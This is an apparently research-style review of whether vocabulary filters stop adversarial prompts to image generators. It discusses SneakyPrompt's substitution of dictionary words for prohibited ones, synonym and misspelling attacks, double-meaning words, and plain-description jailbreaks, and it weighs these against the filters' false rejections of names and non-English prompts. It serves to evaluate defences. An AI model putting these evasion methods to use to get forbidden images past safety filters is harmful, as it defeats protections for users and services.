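*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that language models link made-up words to the same meanings people do. The study reused a 50-question experiment in which 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as the Italian for "alcoholism", with two made-up words and chose the made-up word that seemed closer in meaning. Chen and colleagues gave the questions to five language models from 2024 and 2025, using two versions of the instructions for each. The models agreed with individual people between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.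 Only one of the ten runs was reliably better than chance, and it came from Minerva, a fairly small model trained with Italian as a main language.

An older and much simpler program, fastText, agreed with people 66.3% of the time. This is close to the best possible score, because participants disagreed so often that always giving the majority's answer would have matched at most about 71% of their answers. The comparison somewhat favors fastText, though, because the experimenters had used its scores to choose the words.

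Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens may explain the difference. FastText represents a string by all the overlapping groups of letters in it, so it can use any meaningful piece. A language model receives only one split of the string into tokens, so a meaningful piece helps mainly if the tokenizer keeps it whole. GPT-4o's tokenizer divides the made-up word "mesetta" into mes·etta, which preserves an Italian ending for small things. It divides "silargloipe" into sil·arg·lo·ipe, none of which means much. Among real words, "glitter" becomes gl·itter, which keeps the "gl" also found in "glow", but "glisten" becomes g·listen, which splits it.

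This is only a suggestion, and the scarcity of Italian in the training data may matter as much. The models did a little better when the question was reversed and they had to choose between two real words for one made-up word. Five of the ten runs then beat chance, and the best reached 59.7%, about the same as fastText's 58.1%.

A much more favourable picture comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They gave language models short texts that look like garbage to a person, then asked ordinary questions about them. One set of texts concerned things that do not exist, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and another consisted of simple arithmetic problems. For comparison they used the original texts, and versions with the words shuffled and stray symbols inserted. The average scores of five models were:

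| Text | Questions about invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled, with stray symbols | 54% | 27% |

Unreadable text can still contain words, however. A sentence about the share price of a company called GoldMine became a jumble of computer code and bits of German that still included "stock", "GoldMine" and "20%". Duan and colleagues conclude that the models ignore the noise and work out the meaning from the relevant pieces. Because they picked these texts for being intelligible to models, the experiment shows that such texts exist but provides little evidence about strings typed at random.

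The surrounding words can also help convey what a non-word means. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that language models often still translate a sentence when the instruction to do so is too misspelt for a person to read. The names of the two languages and the sentence itself stayed legible, so the models could infer the task. Image prompts probably work in a similar way. If a prompt asks for an unknown thing singing on a branch, the ordinary words already suggest a bird, so less depends on the unknown word.

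Language models can also make up words that convey a requested meaning. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), a model invented words for given meanings, and speakers of different languages could partly understand them. The model was given a meaning for each word, whereas the software that produced "silargloipe" only imitates the spelling patterns of a language. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with the Italian results.

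A made-up word that works with one encoder may not work with another. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how different language models arrange the same sentences in their internal spaces, and found that the models agreed less when nonsense words replaced the meaningful ones. This fits Millière's mixed results in moving made-up words from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E mini. It also suggests that a list of known adversarial strings would become less effective when a service changes its encoder.

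None of these language-model studies examined images, and most tested chat models, which can write out a guess at what garbled text means before they answer. A text encoder can't do this, so the chat results may overstate how well it interprets gibberish. They apply more directly to services where a language model rewrites the prompt first, because a rewriter that deciphers an odd string would give the image generator a plain description of what the string means.

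### Which strings carry little meaning?

A string is least likely to evoke a chosen subject when the tokenizer splits it into pieces that are not recognisable. Random consonants are the clearest example, though "silargloipe" evokes almost as little despite being pronounceable. "Bodubo" may slightly suggest roundness. The ending of "mesetta" suggests something small, but not what it is. Macaronic words, which combine parts of words from different languages, suggest far more about their subject.

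A string that carries little meaning can still produce consistent pictures, as Fraser's "wtxmtb" does, but nobody could have predicted this from its letters. Someone who wants a particular picture might never find a string like this that produces it.

Strings can carry more or less meaning for a text encoder, but a vocabulary filter only checks whether each word is on its list of allowed words. It rejects both "silargloipe" and Millière's lizard word, "eidelucertlagarzard", although only the second is known to produce lizards. It would also reject "hibachi" if the list left it out, and it accepts "object", which hardly suggests any picture. The filter therefore blocks the few unlisted strings that carry a forbidden subject, along with the many that carry nothing or something harmless. A filter that measured embeddings could in principle judge strings by meaning instead, but only as well as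 the embeddings reflect what the generator will draw.

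## What happened when a vocabulary filter was tested?

A fair test of a vocabulary filter has to let the attack adapt, because people who want a forbidden picture can switch from made-up words to ordinary ones once the filter is in place. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on Stable Diffusion in *SneakyPrompt*. The filter barely reduced the success of their automated attack, though the attack needed a few more tries.

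### From made-up words to dictionary words

SneakyPrompt is a program that replaces the words that trigger a filter, submits the new prompt to the image generator, and uses the response to guide its next attempt. In the May 2023 draft of *SneakyPrompt*, the replacements were mostly made-up words. Yang and colleagues suggested in that draft that a service could reject words that aren't in a dictionary. They said no existing filter did this and expected it to work against some older attacks that use odd spellings such as "n1ce". But they called the idea naive and did not test it, because a future attack could use only real words.

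They built that attack themselves for the published version, which appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference. A harmless example shows the change. The original sentence is "The dog's wet nose nuzzled its owner's hand", and the service prohibits dogs:

- In the draft, the program replaced "dog's" with "wulwab".
- In the published version, it replaced "dog's" with "maintenance".

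A blocklist containing "dog" allows both new sentences. A vocabulary filter rejects the one with "wulwab" but allows the one with "maintenance", which got DALL-E 2 to draw a dog. A filter that measures perplexity might flag the strange phrase "The maintenance wet nose", but a vocabulary filter cannot, because it checks one word at a time.

The rest of the sentence already suggests a dog, and one of the paper's cat examples still contains the word "tabby". Yang and colleagues don't report what the generator draws when the prohibited word is left out, so it isn't clear how much the word "maintenance" contributes. The vocabulary filter fails either way, because every word in the sentence is on its list of allowed words.

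### Six checks, with and without the word filter

The tested filter rejected every prompt containing a non-English word. Yang and colleagues then limited the attack to the 10,000 most common English words. The list ranks words by their frequency in Google's Trillion Word Corpus, according to *word list google*, the npm page for a software package that contains the same list. An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which words a service has approved, because any list that ordinary people can use has to include the most common ones.

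This filter was stricter than the multilingual one that Millière had in mind. A multilingual list of approved words would include the same common English words, so the same prompts would pass, and attackers could also use its foreign words.

Yang and colleagues added the word filter to six existing checks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Two examine the prompt, one with a blocklist and the other with a trained text classifier. The other four examine the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's built-in check compares the picture's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts and blocks the picture if any cosine similarity is too high. Two more are classifiers trained to recognise forbidden pictures, one of them using CLIP embeddings. The last is a harmless stand-in that blocks pictures of dogs and cats.

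They measured two bypass rates. The first-use rate is the share of prompts for which the program eventually found a version that got through. The re-use rate takes the versions that succeeded once, submits them again, and counts how often they get through. Re-use matters because people can share prompts that work. In the table, each cell gives the figure without the word filter and then with it:

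| Existing check | First-use bypass rate | Re-use bypass rate | Mean number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 2.26 → 4.51 |
| Text classifier | 78.84% → 73.61% | 100% → 100% | 19.65 → 22.78 |
| Built-in image check | 100% → 100% | 69.35% → 65.51% | 9.51 → 12.65 |
| Image classifier | 100% → 100% | 71.52% → 64.12% | 17.18 → 19.81 |
| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | 100% → 100% | 69.71% → 67.36% | 22.28 → 22.31 |
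| Dog and cat classifier | 99.43% → 100% | 59.25% → 56.16% | 17.25 → 21.43 |

The blocklist row is the closest to the vocabulary filter that supporters would probably build, since a blocklist combined with an English word filter works like a list of approved English words without the banned ones. The blocklist had rejected all of the original prompts. With both filters in place, the program still found a way through for every prompt, after between four and five tries on average.

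Although the first-use rate was 100%, not every attempt succeeded. With the built-in check and the word filter, the program submitted about 13 prompts for each success. Some were refused, and others passed but produced a picture too far from the original request. Thirteen tries is very few for a program, and the word filter accounts for only about three of them. The extra tries would matter more on a service that suspended accounts after a handful of refusals.

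The word filter can't have directly caused the drop in re-use from 69.35% to 65.51%, because a prompt that passes a lookup once will pass it again. For the same reason, the re-use rate for both text checks stays at 100%. A prompt that passes an image check can fail it later, because the generator starts from different random noise and produces a new picture each time. Yang and colleagues suggest that under the word filter the program sometimes chooses a synonym that works once but not again. If so, the filter lowers re-use indirectly, by pushing the attack towards slightly less reliable prompts.

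Even this small effect is uncertain. Yang and colleagues give no error margins for the bypass rates, and with 200 prompts, chance could produce a gap of four points. But the re-use rate fell for all four image checks, so there is probably some real effect. The increase in tries with the built-in check is much too large to be due to chance.

First-use success fell notably only with the text classifier, from 78.84% to 73.61%. The classifier on its own reduced success considerably more than that. The program failed against it for about a fifth of the prompts but always succeeded against the blocklist, so a trained classifier was clearly a better addition than a word list.

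Yang and colleagues write that the word filter lowered the bypass rate by an average of 3.75 points and added an average of 3.11 tries. Averaging the rows of their table gives a drop of 2.78 points for re-use and 0.78 points for first use, with 2.56 extra tries. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The figures in the text make the filter look slightly more effective than those in the table, but the conclusion is the same.

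### Misspellings and synonyms

Yang and colleagues also tried three older attacks, originally designed to fool programs that classify text. TextBugger mainly alters the letters in important words. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. BAE hides part of the text and has a language model called BERT fill the gap. None of them was adapted to the word filter. These are their bypass rates against the built-in image check, again without the word filter and then with it:

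| Attack | How it changes words | First use | Re-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | mostly altered letters | 100% → 36.38% | 38.65% → 18.42% |
| TextFooler | synonyms | 99.20% → 99.20% | 29.01% → 29.01% |
| BAE | a language model's suggestions | 93.57% → 90.38% | 26.85% → 17.25% |

The filter blocked nearly two thirds of TextBugger's prompts. The rest presumably contained only real words, either because TextBugger had swapped in a whole word or because a changed letter happened to produce one. TextFooler's results didn't change, as one would expect if all its synonyms are English words. BAE's results fell a little on first use and more on re-use. The paper gives no reason, but BAE's language model may sometimes produce a name or a fragment that isn't on an English word list.

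The filter worked quite well against TextBugger but did nothing against TextFooler. The TextFooler result is the more useful guide for a service, because attackers can choose their method after they find out about the filter. The TextBugger result applies to people who don't notice the filter or don't bother to change their approach. There may be many such people, so the filter could reduce the number of forbidden pictures for a while, even though it doesn't stop determined attackers.

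Neither version of the paper reports how well the original SneakyPrompt, which uses made-up words, does against the filter. It would presumably fail almost every time.

### How good is the evidence?

GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, wrote the 200 forbidden prompts. Another 100 harmless prompts about dogs and cats were used for the dog and cat classifier. Prompts from a single language model are likely to resemble each other more than prompts from 200 different people would. They also tend to be full sentences with plenty of context, which makes it easier to replace one word without losing the subject. A short prompt such as "dog" would give the attack much less context to use.

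The test included no legitimate prompts, so it can't show the filter's false positive rate. It also used only one generator, an early version of Stable Diffusion that processes prompts with CLIP. Yang and colleagues also attacked DALL-E 2 and got past its built-in filters for 57.15% of prompts, but they didn't add the word filter to that system. A newer generator that processes prompts with a language model might render "maintenance" more literally, which would make odd replacements less useful. It might equally be better at inferring the subject from the rest of the sentence.

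It is also unclear what counts as a bypass. The draft counts one only if the picture keeps the original meaning, while the published version counts every prompt that gets through. Yet the bypass rates without the word filter are the same in both. The draft's formula divides successes by total tries, which could never give 100% when each success took nine or ten tries. The published definition is therefore probably the accurate one, and the bypass rates are upper limits on how often the attack produced a forbidden picture.

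The evidence that the meaning survived comes from a separate measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares two collections of pictures, and a lower score means that the collections are more alike. Yang and colleagues compared each attack's pictures with about 40,000 real pictures of forbidden kinds. These are the scores for first-use prompts against the built-in check, with two reference points:

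| Pictures compared with the real forbidden ones | FID |
|---|---|
| Original prompts, all checks switched off | 113 |
| SneakyPrompt, no word filter | 132 |
| SneakyPrompt, with the word filter | 134 |
| TextFooler, no word filter | 180 |
| TextBugger, no word filter | 190 |
| Pictures of cats and dogs | 299 |

Limiting SneakyPrompt to dictionary words barely changed how closely its pictures resembled forbidden ones. This is the strongest evidence that the attack survived the filter rather than just getting harmless pictures through. TextFooler's pictures resembled the forbidden ones less, so some of its synonyms probably got through because they changed the subject. TextFooler's 99.20% figure therefore overstates the threat by an unknown amount.

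FID describes a collection of pictures as a whole, so it can't show whether nearly all of SneakyPrompt's pictures were somewhat close to the forbidden content or whether most were very close and a few were unrelated. A count by human judges would have shown which was true, but the paper doesn't include one.

The built-in check was also fairly weak, blocking only 63% of the original prompts, so over a third would have passed without any attack. The blocklist is a better baseline for judging the word filter, since it blocked every original prompt and the attack still got past the two together.

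### A trillion combinations

It may seem surprising that ordinary words can replace made-up ones so easily. Part of the answer is simply how many combinations there are. SneakyPrompt can put up to three items in place of one prohibited word. If it can choose from a list of *n* items and use the same one more than once, there are *n*³ combinations:

| What the program can choose from | Three-item combinations |
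|---|---|
| 29,127 tokens (the default) | 24.7 trillion |
| 10,000 words | 1 trillion |
| 1,000 words | 1 billion |
| 100 words | 1 million |

Moving from tokens to common words cuts the number of combinations by a factor of about 25, but a trillion remain for each prohibited word. Shortening the list further doesn't help much. With only 1,000 approved words, the filter would be nearly useless to ordinary people and would still allow a billion combinations.

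Nobody has counted how many of these combinations produce the right picture, but a test by Yang and colleagues allows a rough estimate. For comparison, they ran a program that picked tokens at random, with no word filter in place. It needed 1,094 tries on average to get a suitable picture past the built-in check, which suggests that about one combination in a thousand worked. Dictionary words may well do worse than tokens, but even if only one combination in a million worked, the 10,000 words would still supply about a million working combinations for each prohibited word.

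The word filter increased the number of tries needed, which suggests that dictionary words work somewhat less well. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to the smaller choice of tokens. But in another of their experiments, a larger choice led to more tries, so size alone can't explain it. It seems more likely that common words are less flexible, because each has its own meaning that affects the picture, while a string of fragments can resemble the prohibited word without adding much else.

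A service could respond by taking words off the approved list when they turn up in successful attacks. That would remove words like "maintenance" and "glucose", which replaced "cat" in another of the paper's examples but have nothing to do with animals. People with ordinary requests would be inconvenienced, and nearly all the other combinations would remain available. A stricter list could leave out personal names, which would stop two of the paper's four animal examples because they contain "gregory" and "walt". But as Millière pointed out, legitimate prompts use names too.

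### Dictionary words with more than one picture

Ordinary words can also lead to a prohibited subject more directly, because many of them have two meanings. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, wrote 17 prompts around such words and had DALL-E 2 draw 12 pictures for each. For "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", which a person would read as referring to one kind of bat, DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and the wooden bat in 11 of the 12 pictures. For "a crane carrying a heavy material, fish in the background", it drew both the bird and the machine in all 12. Over the 17 prompts, both meanings appeared in 164 of 204 pictures, or about 80%.

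A list of approved words has only one entry for "crane", so a service that prohibits birds can't use it to allow the machine and reject the bird. If the service approves the word, a prompt about a building site can produce a bird, but if it leaves the word out, nobody can ask for the machine by name.

Rassin and colleagues chose their prompts to bring out this behaviour, usually by adding context that suited the less common meaning. Without any context, only "bass" and "date" produced both meanings. The 80% figure therefore shows what well-chosen prompts can do, but it is poor evidence of how often the behaviour happens by accident. Attackers also choose their prompts, so well-chosen prompts are the relevant case for a filter.

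In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured how often image generators accidentally draw two meanings of a word in the same picture. They prompted 11 open generators with 171 ambiguous words, one word at a time, and collected 50 pictures per word from each generator. Human judges found two meanings together in only about 5% of the pictures, and the rate did not depend on model size. Rassin and colleagues had suspected that small models look better on this test only because they follow prompts less faithfully. One result fits that suspicion, since CogView 4 drew the fewest pictures with two meanings but also ignored the prompt unusually often.

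The 5% understates the problem for a filter because it counts only pictures that show both meanings at once. It excludes pictures that show only the less common meaning, such as a bird when the service approved "crane" for the machine. The same study found that some ordinary words produce famous characters. "Stitch" frequently produced the cartoon character of that name, and "bat" often produced Batman. A service that prohibited pictures of Batman could leave his name off the approved list, but leaving out "bat" as well would be impractical.

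Translation adds another source of double meanings. Many services translate foreign prompts into English before encoding them. The Russian word "свидание" means a romantic meeting, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 Russian words and phrases of this kind with the generator Playground 2.5. Half of the pictures showed an unintended meaning. The share fell to 22% when a language model first expanded the Russian prompt into a fuller description. A multilingual vocabulary filter that checks the Russian word is therefore checking less ambiguous text than the encoder receives.

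### Why one word can hold two subjects

White and Cotterell (2022) suggest in *Schrödinger's Bat* that CLIP's embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of the word's meanings. They tested this explanation on Stable Diffusion in two steps.

White and Cotterell started by averaging the embeddings of two unrelated prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generating pictures from the result. Both subjects appeared in 41.5% of the pictures, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. They report only pairs for which the method worked, so these figures show that the generator can draw two subjects from one mixed embedding, but not how often it does. Closely related words behaved differently, with "cat" and "dog" merging into a single hybrid animal. Matsuhira and colleagues later studied the same kind of mixed embedding on a larger scale.

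They then looked for the separate meanings of a single word. For "bat", they wrote sets of three similar sentences, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They compared the embedding of "bat" across the three sentences and found one direction that stood for the animal and another for the baseball bat. When they removed one direction from an ambiguous prompt's embedding and strengthened the other, the pictures changed to match. For example, they could turn the bass a man was holding from an instrument into a fish.

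A translation program also starts with an ambiguous embedding, but it has to output one word, which settles the meaning. An image generator has no such step, so both meanings can appear in the picture.

A text-to-image model can draw a subject that the prompt doesn't name. Rassin and colleagues gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site". The description fits a crane, and DALL-E 2 drew both the bird and a construction crane. When they shortened the description to "a bird", the construction crane did not appear. So if a service prohibited pictures of construction cranes and removed "crane" from its approved list, a prompt about a bird could still produce one. This is a single example, but it shows that an innocent description of one meaning of a word can produce a picture of another meaning, even when the prompt doesn't contain the word.

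Double meanings don't explain all the replacements SneakyPrompt found, such as "maintenance" for a dog and "glucose" for a cat. In those examples, the surrounding sentence probably conveys much of the subject, and the replacement may only need to avoid interfering with it. Yang and colleagues show that such prompts get through and roughly how similar the pictures are, but they don't trace what each word contributes to the embedding.

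### Plain descriptions

An attacker may need only a plain description such as "a small feathered animal with a beak", without strange combinations or double meanings, because any usable list lets those words through. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* that several kinds of plain-language prompts got forbidden pictures from Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen in 49% to 74% of attempts. They made 150 attempts for each kind of prompt under the services' normal safety settings.

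The companies don't publish how their filters work, so these results are only indirect evidence about vocabulary filters. They show that people can get past much more capable checks with ordinary sentences, which a vocabulary filter would have almost no grounds to reject. A longer or more carefully chosen list wouldn't change this, because these sentences describe something forbidden using words that are each acceptable on their own.

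## How many legitimate prompts would a vocabulary filter reject?

Millière expected a vocabulary filter to reject legitimate prompts, particularly those containing names or typing errors, but no published study seems to have measured how many. *OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark of harmless image prompts that services wrongly refuse, but its prompts look harmful, so it wouldn't show how often a filter rejects an unusual surname. The best evidence comes from public logs of real prompts, most of them from 2022 and 2023.

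Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, counted the terms in 2.2 million prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people gave to Stable Diffusion in 2022. "Artstation", the name of a website where illustrators show their work, appears in 484,898 of them, or about 22%. It isn't in an ordinary dictionary, so a filter that allowed only dictionary words would have rejected more than a fifth of the prompts for that word alone.

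A service could easily fix this by approving "artstation", but it would have to keep updating the list as fashions in prompting change. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) found that by late 2023 the word had dropped out of the ten most common phrases on Midjourney, another image generator, probably because newer models no longer needed it to make good pictures.

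### Names, tags and typing errors

Artists' names are the best-measured kind of unlisted word. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) found one artist's name in 14.7% of a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, and several in 10.8%. A filter whose list has no artists' names could therefore reject up to about a quarter of these prompts. The figure would be somewhat lower because some names, such as James Jean, consist of common words.

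Approving the most popular names would help less than it once did. In DiffusionDB, the illustrator Greg Rutkowski appears in 9.58% of the prompts that mention anyone by name, according to McCormack and colleagues. In their Midjourney log from late 2023, the most popular artist was the film director Wes Anderson, with only 0.51%. An encyclopedia wouldn't list all the names either. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) found that people mostly name living artists who post on ArtStation, and some use pseudonyms. *Stylebreeder* (2024) counted 389,215 uses of the pseudonym "WLOP" and 99,543 of "Guweiz" on the image site Artbreeder.

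Artists' names may matter less today. Su and colleagues found that they often had little or no effect on the style of pictures from two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, so people may have stopped typing them. But the logs contain many other kinds of legitimate words that a standard dictionary is likely to lack:

| Kind of word | Examples from real prompts |
|---|---|
| Places | Shinjuku |
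| Characters and fictional places | Ochako Uraraka, Yoda, Gensokyo |
| Brands and studios | Nikon, Pixar |
| Camera and picture settings | iso100, 50mm, 8k, 16:9 |
| Community tags | 1girl, highres |

Several of these come from CivitAI, a site for sharing image models and pictures. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) analysed prompts from the site. Much of its content would break other sites' rules, but a tag like "highres" is harmless.

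Words missing from a filter's list can also be the ones that matter most to the user. Xie and colleagues ranked the terms in a collection of prompts by the average rating, from 1 to 10, that people gave the resulting pictures. "Shinjuku" came first, and most of the top terms were artists' names, such as "Afremov". The lowest-rated terms included "teacher", "someone" and "funny", which any list would contain. The names may not have improved the pictures, since people who name an artist may write more careful prompts in general.

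The same study compared the prompts with a vocabulary taken from a million captions of the kind used to train Stable Diffusion. That vocabulary contained only 43% of the terms in DiffusionDB and 26% of those in a Midjourney log. These figures seem to count each distinct term once, so a surname that one person typed counts as much as "of", and they are a poor guide to the share of prompts a filter would reject. The Midjourney terms also include links to reference pictures. But DiffusionDB has 182,386 distinct terms, so about 104,000 of them never appeared in the captions, too many for anyone to review by hand each time prompt fashions change.

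No study seems to have counted typing errors in image prompts, but two have counted them in other prompts. *WaLLM* (2025) found spelling errors in 9% of the free-form questions people sent to a chatbot on WhatsApp. *PromptSet* (2024) estimates that about one in eight prompts that programmers write into their software contains a typing error.

*PromptSet* ran a spellchecker, which works much like a vocabulary filter, and it flagged nearly 28,000 words. The researchers set aside about 11,000 that had capital letters or underscores, since many flags were on names and code, and checked 200 of the rest by hand. Only 33% to 40% of those were real errors. If the words set aside contained few errors, only about a fifth to a quarter of all the flagged words were typing errors, and the rest were words the writer had meant to type. The paper's estimates imply roughly 50,000 prompts, or about one flagged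 word for every two prompts. Programmers use a lot of technical terms, so this is only a rough guide to image prompts.

### Other languages

An English word list would reject nearly every prompt in another language. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) classified 98.3% of its unique prompts as English and found 34 languages with at least 100 prompts. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) put the non-English share on CivitAI at 3%. McCormack and colleagues found that the non-English share on Midjourney rose from about 0.1% in mid-2022 to 0.9% in late 2023.

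These counts are rough. Wang and colleagues found about 4,600 French prompts in DiffusionDB, or 0.25%, while McCormack and colleagues found 0.027% in their version of the same collection. Language detectors probably have trouble classifying a string of names and style tags. The logs also come from communities that mostly use English, so the share is presumably higher on a service with customers worldwide.

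Adding a dictionary for each language would only partly solve the problem. German speakers join nouns freely, so a dictionary may contain the words for "butterfly" and "wing" but not "Schmetterlingsflügel", a butterfly's wing. In Gujarati, the equivalents of "from", "to" and "in" attach to the end of the noun. A filter could accept any listed word with a known prefix or ending, but this rule can also let through strings that aren't words, such as the misspelling "presenation" (pre + senate + ion). Chinese writers don't put spaces between words, so a filter would have to divide each prompt into words before looking them up. The Chinese prompts in *WeGenBench* (2026), a set of test prompts modelled on real use, have a median length of 73 characters.

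### From unlisted words to rejected prompts

A small share of unlisted words can lead to a large share of rejected prompts, because one unlisted word is enough for a rejection. Suppose that a share *p* of all the words people type is unlisted, and that each word in a prompt is unlisted independently of the others. A prompt of *n* words then passes only if all *n* words are listed:

probability of rejection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

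Typical prompts are long enough for this to matter. Xie and colleagues report a median of 26 terms for Stable Diffusion and 20 for Midjourney in 2022, counting each comma as a term. Midjourney prompts then became about a third shorter by late 2023. The shares of unlisted words below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one:

| Unlisted words | 8-word prompt | 15-word prompt | 30-word prompt |
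|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 7.2% | 14% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14% | 26% |
| 2% | 15% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 34% | 54% | 79% |

If 2% of the words in legitimate prompts are missing from the filter's list, the filter rejects about 26% of 15-word prompts and 45% of 30-word prompts. To keep the rejection rate for 15-word prompts below 1%, the list could miss only about one word in 1,500.

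The assumption of independence is wrong in practice, because unlisted words tend to occur together. "Ochako Uraraka" is two unlisted words, and a Polish prompt checked against an English list might contain nothing else. If 2% of words are unlisted, a 15-word prompt contains 0.3 of them on average. The filter would then reject 30% of prompts if no prompt had more than one unlisted word, at most 15% if unlisted words always came in pairs, and only 2% if every unlisted word was in a prompt made up entirely of unlisted words. Finding the rejection rate would therefore require running the filter on whole prompts, not just measuring how common unlisted words are.

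### How often would a rejection be right?

Most rejections would probably be mistakes. Suppose again that 1,000 of a million prompts are adversarial, and that the filter catches 600 of them, which is close to its success against TextBugger. If the filter also rejects 26% of the other 999,000 prompts, the numbers are:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 600 | 400 |
| Legitimate prompts | 259,740 | 739,260 |

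Only 600 of the 260,340 rejected prompts are adversarial, or about 0.2%. Catching all 1,000 adversarial prompts would raise this share only to about 0.4%. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more. At a rate of 1%, about 6% of rejected prompts would be adversarial, and for half of them to be adversarial, the rate would have to fall to 0.06%. If prompts are 15 words long and each word's chance of being missing from the list is independent, that rate would require the list to lack only about one in 25,000 of the words used in legitimate prompts.

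These numbers depend on the assumed share of adversarial prompts, which can't be checked against any public log. If one prompt in ten were adversarial and the other assumptions stayed the same, about 20% of rejected prompts would be adversarial. Even then, a service couldn't reasonably treat a rejection as evidence that a user meant harm, and suspending accounts after a few rejections would mostly punish users with ordinary requests.

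### How long should the list be?

A longer list of allowed words rejects fewer legitimate prompts but gives attackers more words to work with. Spellcheckers involve a similar tradeoff, because a longer dictionary contains more words that a typing error can accidentally match. *Spellcheckers*, a history of the subject, describes a 1989 study in which Damerau and Mays found that shortening the dictionary mostly produced more false alarms on correctly spelled rare words. *Spellchecking by computer* likewise recommends larger or specialised dictionaries, but says there is "no real solution" for proper names because there are too many.

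The case for a long list is at least as strong for a prompt filter. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 approved words would multiply the number of three-word combinations by 1,000. But 10,000 words were already enough for Yang and colleagues' program, so the longer list would help attackers only a little, and much less than it would help legitimate users.

A long multilingual list does make the filter somewhat less secure, because a made-up word is more likely to match a real one by accident, as Fraser's random strings "gopis" and "coxen" did. Leaving out the words for a prohibited subject in one language can also block legitimate prompts in another. "Pie" is French for magpie, so a service that prohibited birds would have to either allow a French word for a bird or reject requests for apple pie. Separate lists for each language would avoid this conflict, but the filter would have to identify the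 prompt's language, and an attacker could try to make it choose the wrong one.

A service could also build its list from its own past prompts. This might work fairly well for regular users, because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic found that wording on CivitAI became more repetitive over seven months. It would work less well for occasional users. People who never submitted the same prompt twice made up 39% of users but wrote only 3% of the unique prompts, so their vocabulary would have little influence on the list, and a high rejection rate among them would barely change the overall rate.

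### Who would bear the cost?

The same people would face rejection repeatedly, because a person's name, home town and language stay the same from one prompt to the next. If rejections were instead spread evenly, with a 26% chance for each prompt, about 91% of people who entered eight prompts would have at least one rejected. The median Midjourney user in late 2023 entered eight prompts in 16 days, as McCormack and colleagues report.

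People with uncommon names have this problem with spellcheckers. I Am Not A Typo, a British campaign, compared the names of babies born in England and Wales in 2021 with Microsoft's British English dictionary. Cambrian News reports that the dictionary lacked 5,492 of the 13,532 names given to at least three babies, or 41%. The campaign later found that 43% were missing for babies born in 2023, according to MadeForMums. In Northern Ireland the figure for 2022 was 42%, and The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) notes that the popular names among those missing were often Irish in origin.

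These percentages count names rather than children, so they overstate the share of people affected, assuming common names are more likely to be in the dictionary. But some common names are missing too. Between 2017 and 2021, parents named 2,328 girls Esmae and 36 children Nigel, yet the dictionary accepted Nigel and not Esmae. Microsoft has since added hundreds of names, so complaints can improve a list, but only after people have experienced the errors.

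Names matter for image generators partly because people ask for text in their pictures. Half of the test prompts in *WeGenBench* involve drawing text. If a filter rejects "keeshond", the user can ask for a fluffy grey dog instead, but a parent making a birthday card for Esmae has no synonym for the name.

Speakers of languages with few digital dictionaries would probably fare worst. According to *SoS* (2026), many image models don't officially support languages other than English. Some large services accept them anyway. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that Imagen and DALL-E 3 rewrote every prompt in English, whatever its original language. Such a service could check the rewritten prompt against an English word list. This would help with ordinary words, but most names would stay unchanged, as might words the translator didn't recognise.

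A vocabulary filter wouldn't treat all English speakers alike either. Blodgett and O'Connor studied 20,000 tweets in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) and found that language detectors classified messages in African-American English as non-English more often than messages from white users, even when the messages were the same length. A filter that chose its word list by detecting the prompt's language would make the same error, and a list based on standard written English would lack some of the dialect's words and spellings.

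A service might not notice in its own tests that its filter rejects legitimate prompts in languages other than English. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets* (2025) combined eight public collections of prompts for testing the safety of image generators and found that only 1.6% of the prompts were not in English. A filter could reject all of those and still do well on the combined collection.

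## Do tests for odd-looking text work better than a dictionary?

A vocabulary filter rejects a rare surname as readily as a made-up word, and it accepts any jumble of listed words. Perplexity tests and gibberish classifiers instead score a prompt by how odd its text looks. No published study seems to have compared either with a vocabulary filter on the same prompts. Separate studies suggest that these tests are very good at catching the garbled strings that older attack programs produce, but that they also flag some ordinary requests and, like vocabulary filters, miss most adversarial prompts written in fluent language.

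### How surprising is a prompt?

A language model reads a text from left to right and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how well those predictions matched the actual text. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is:

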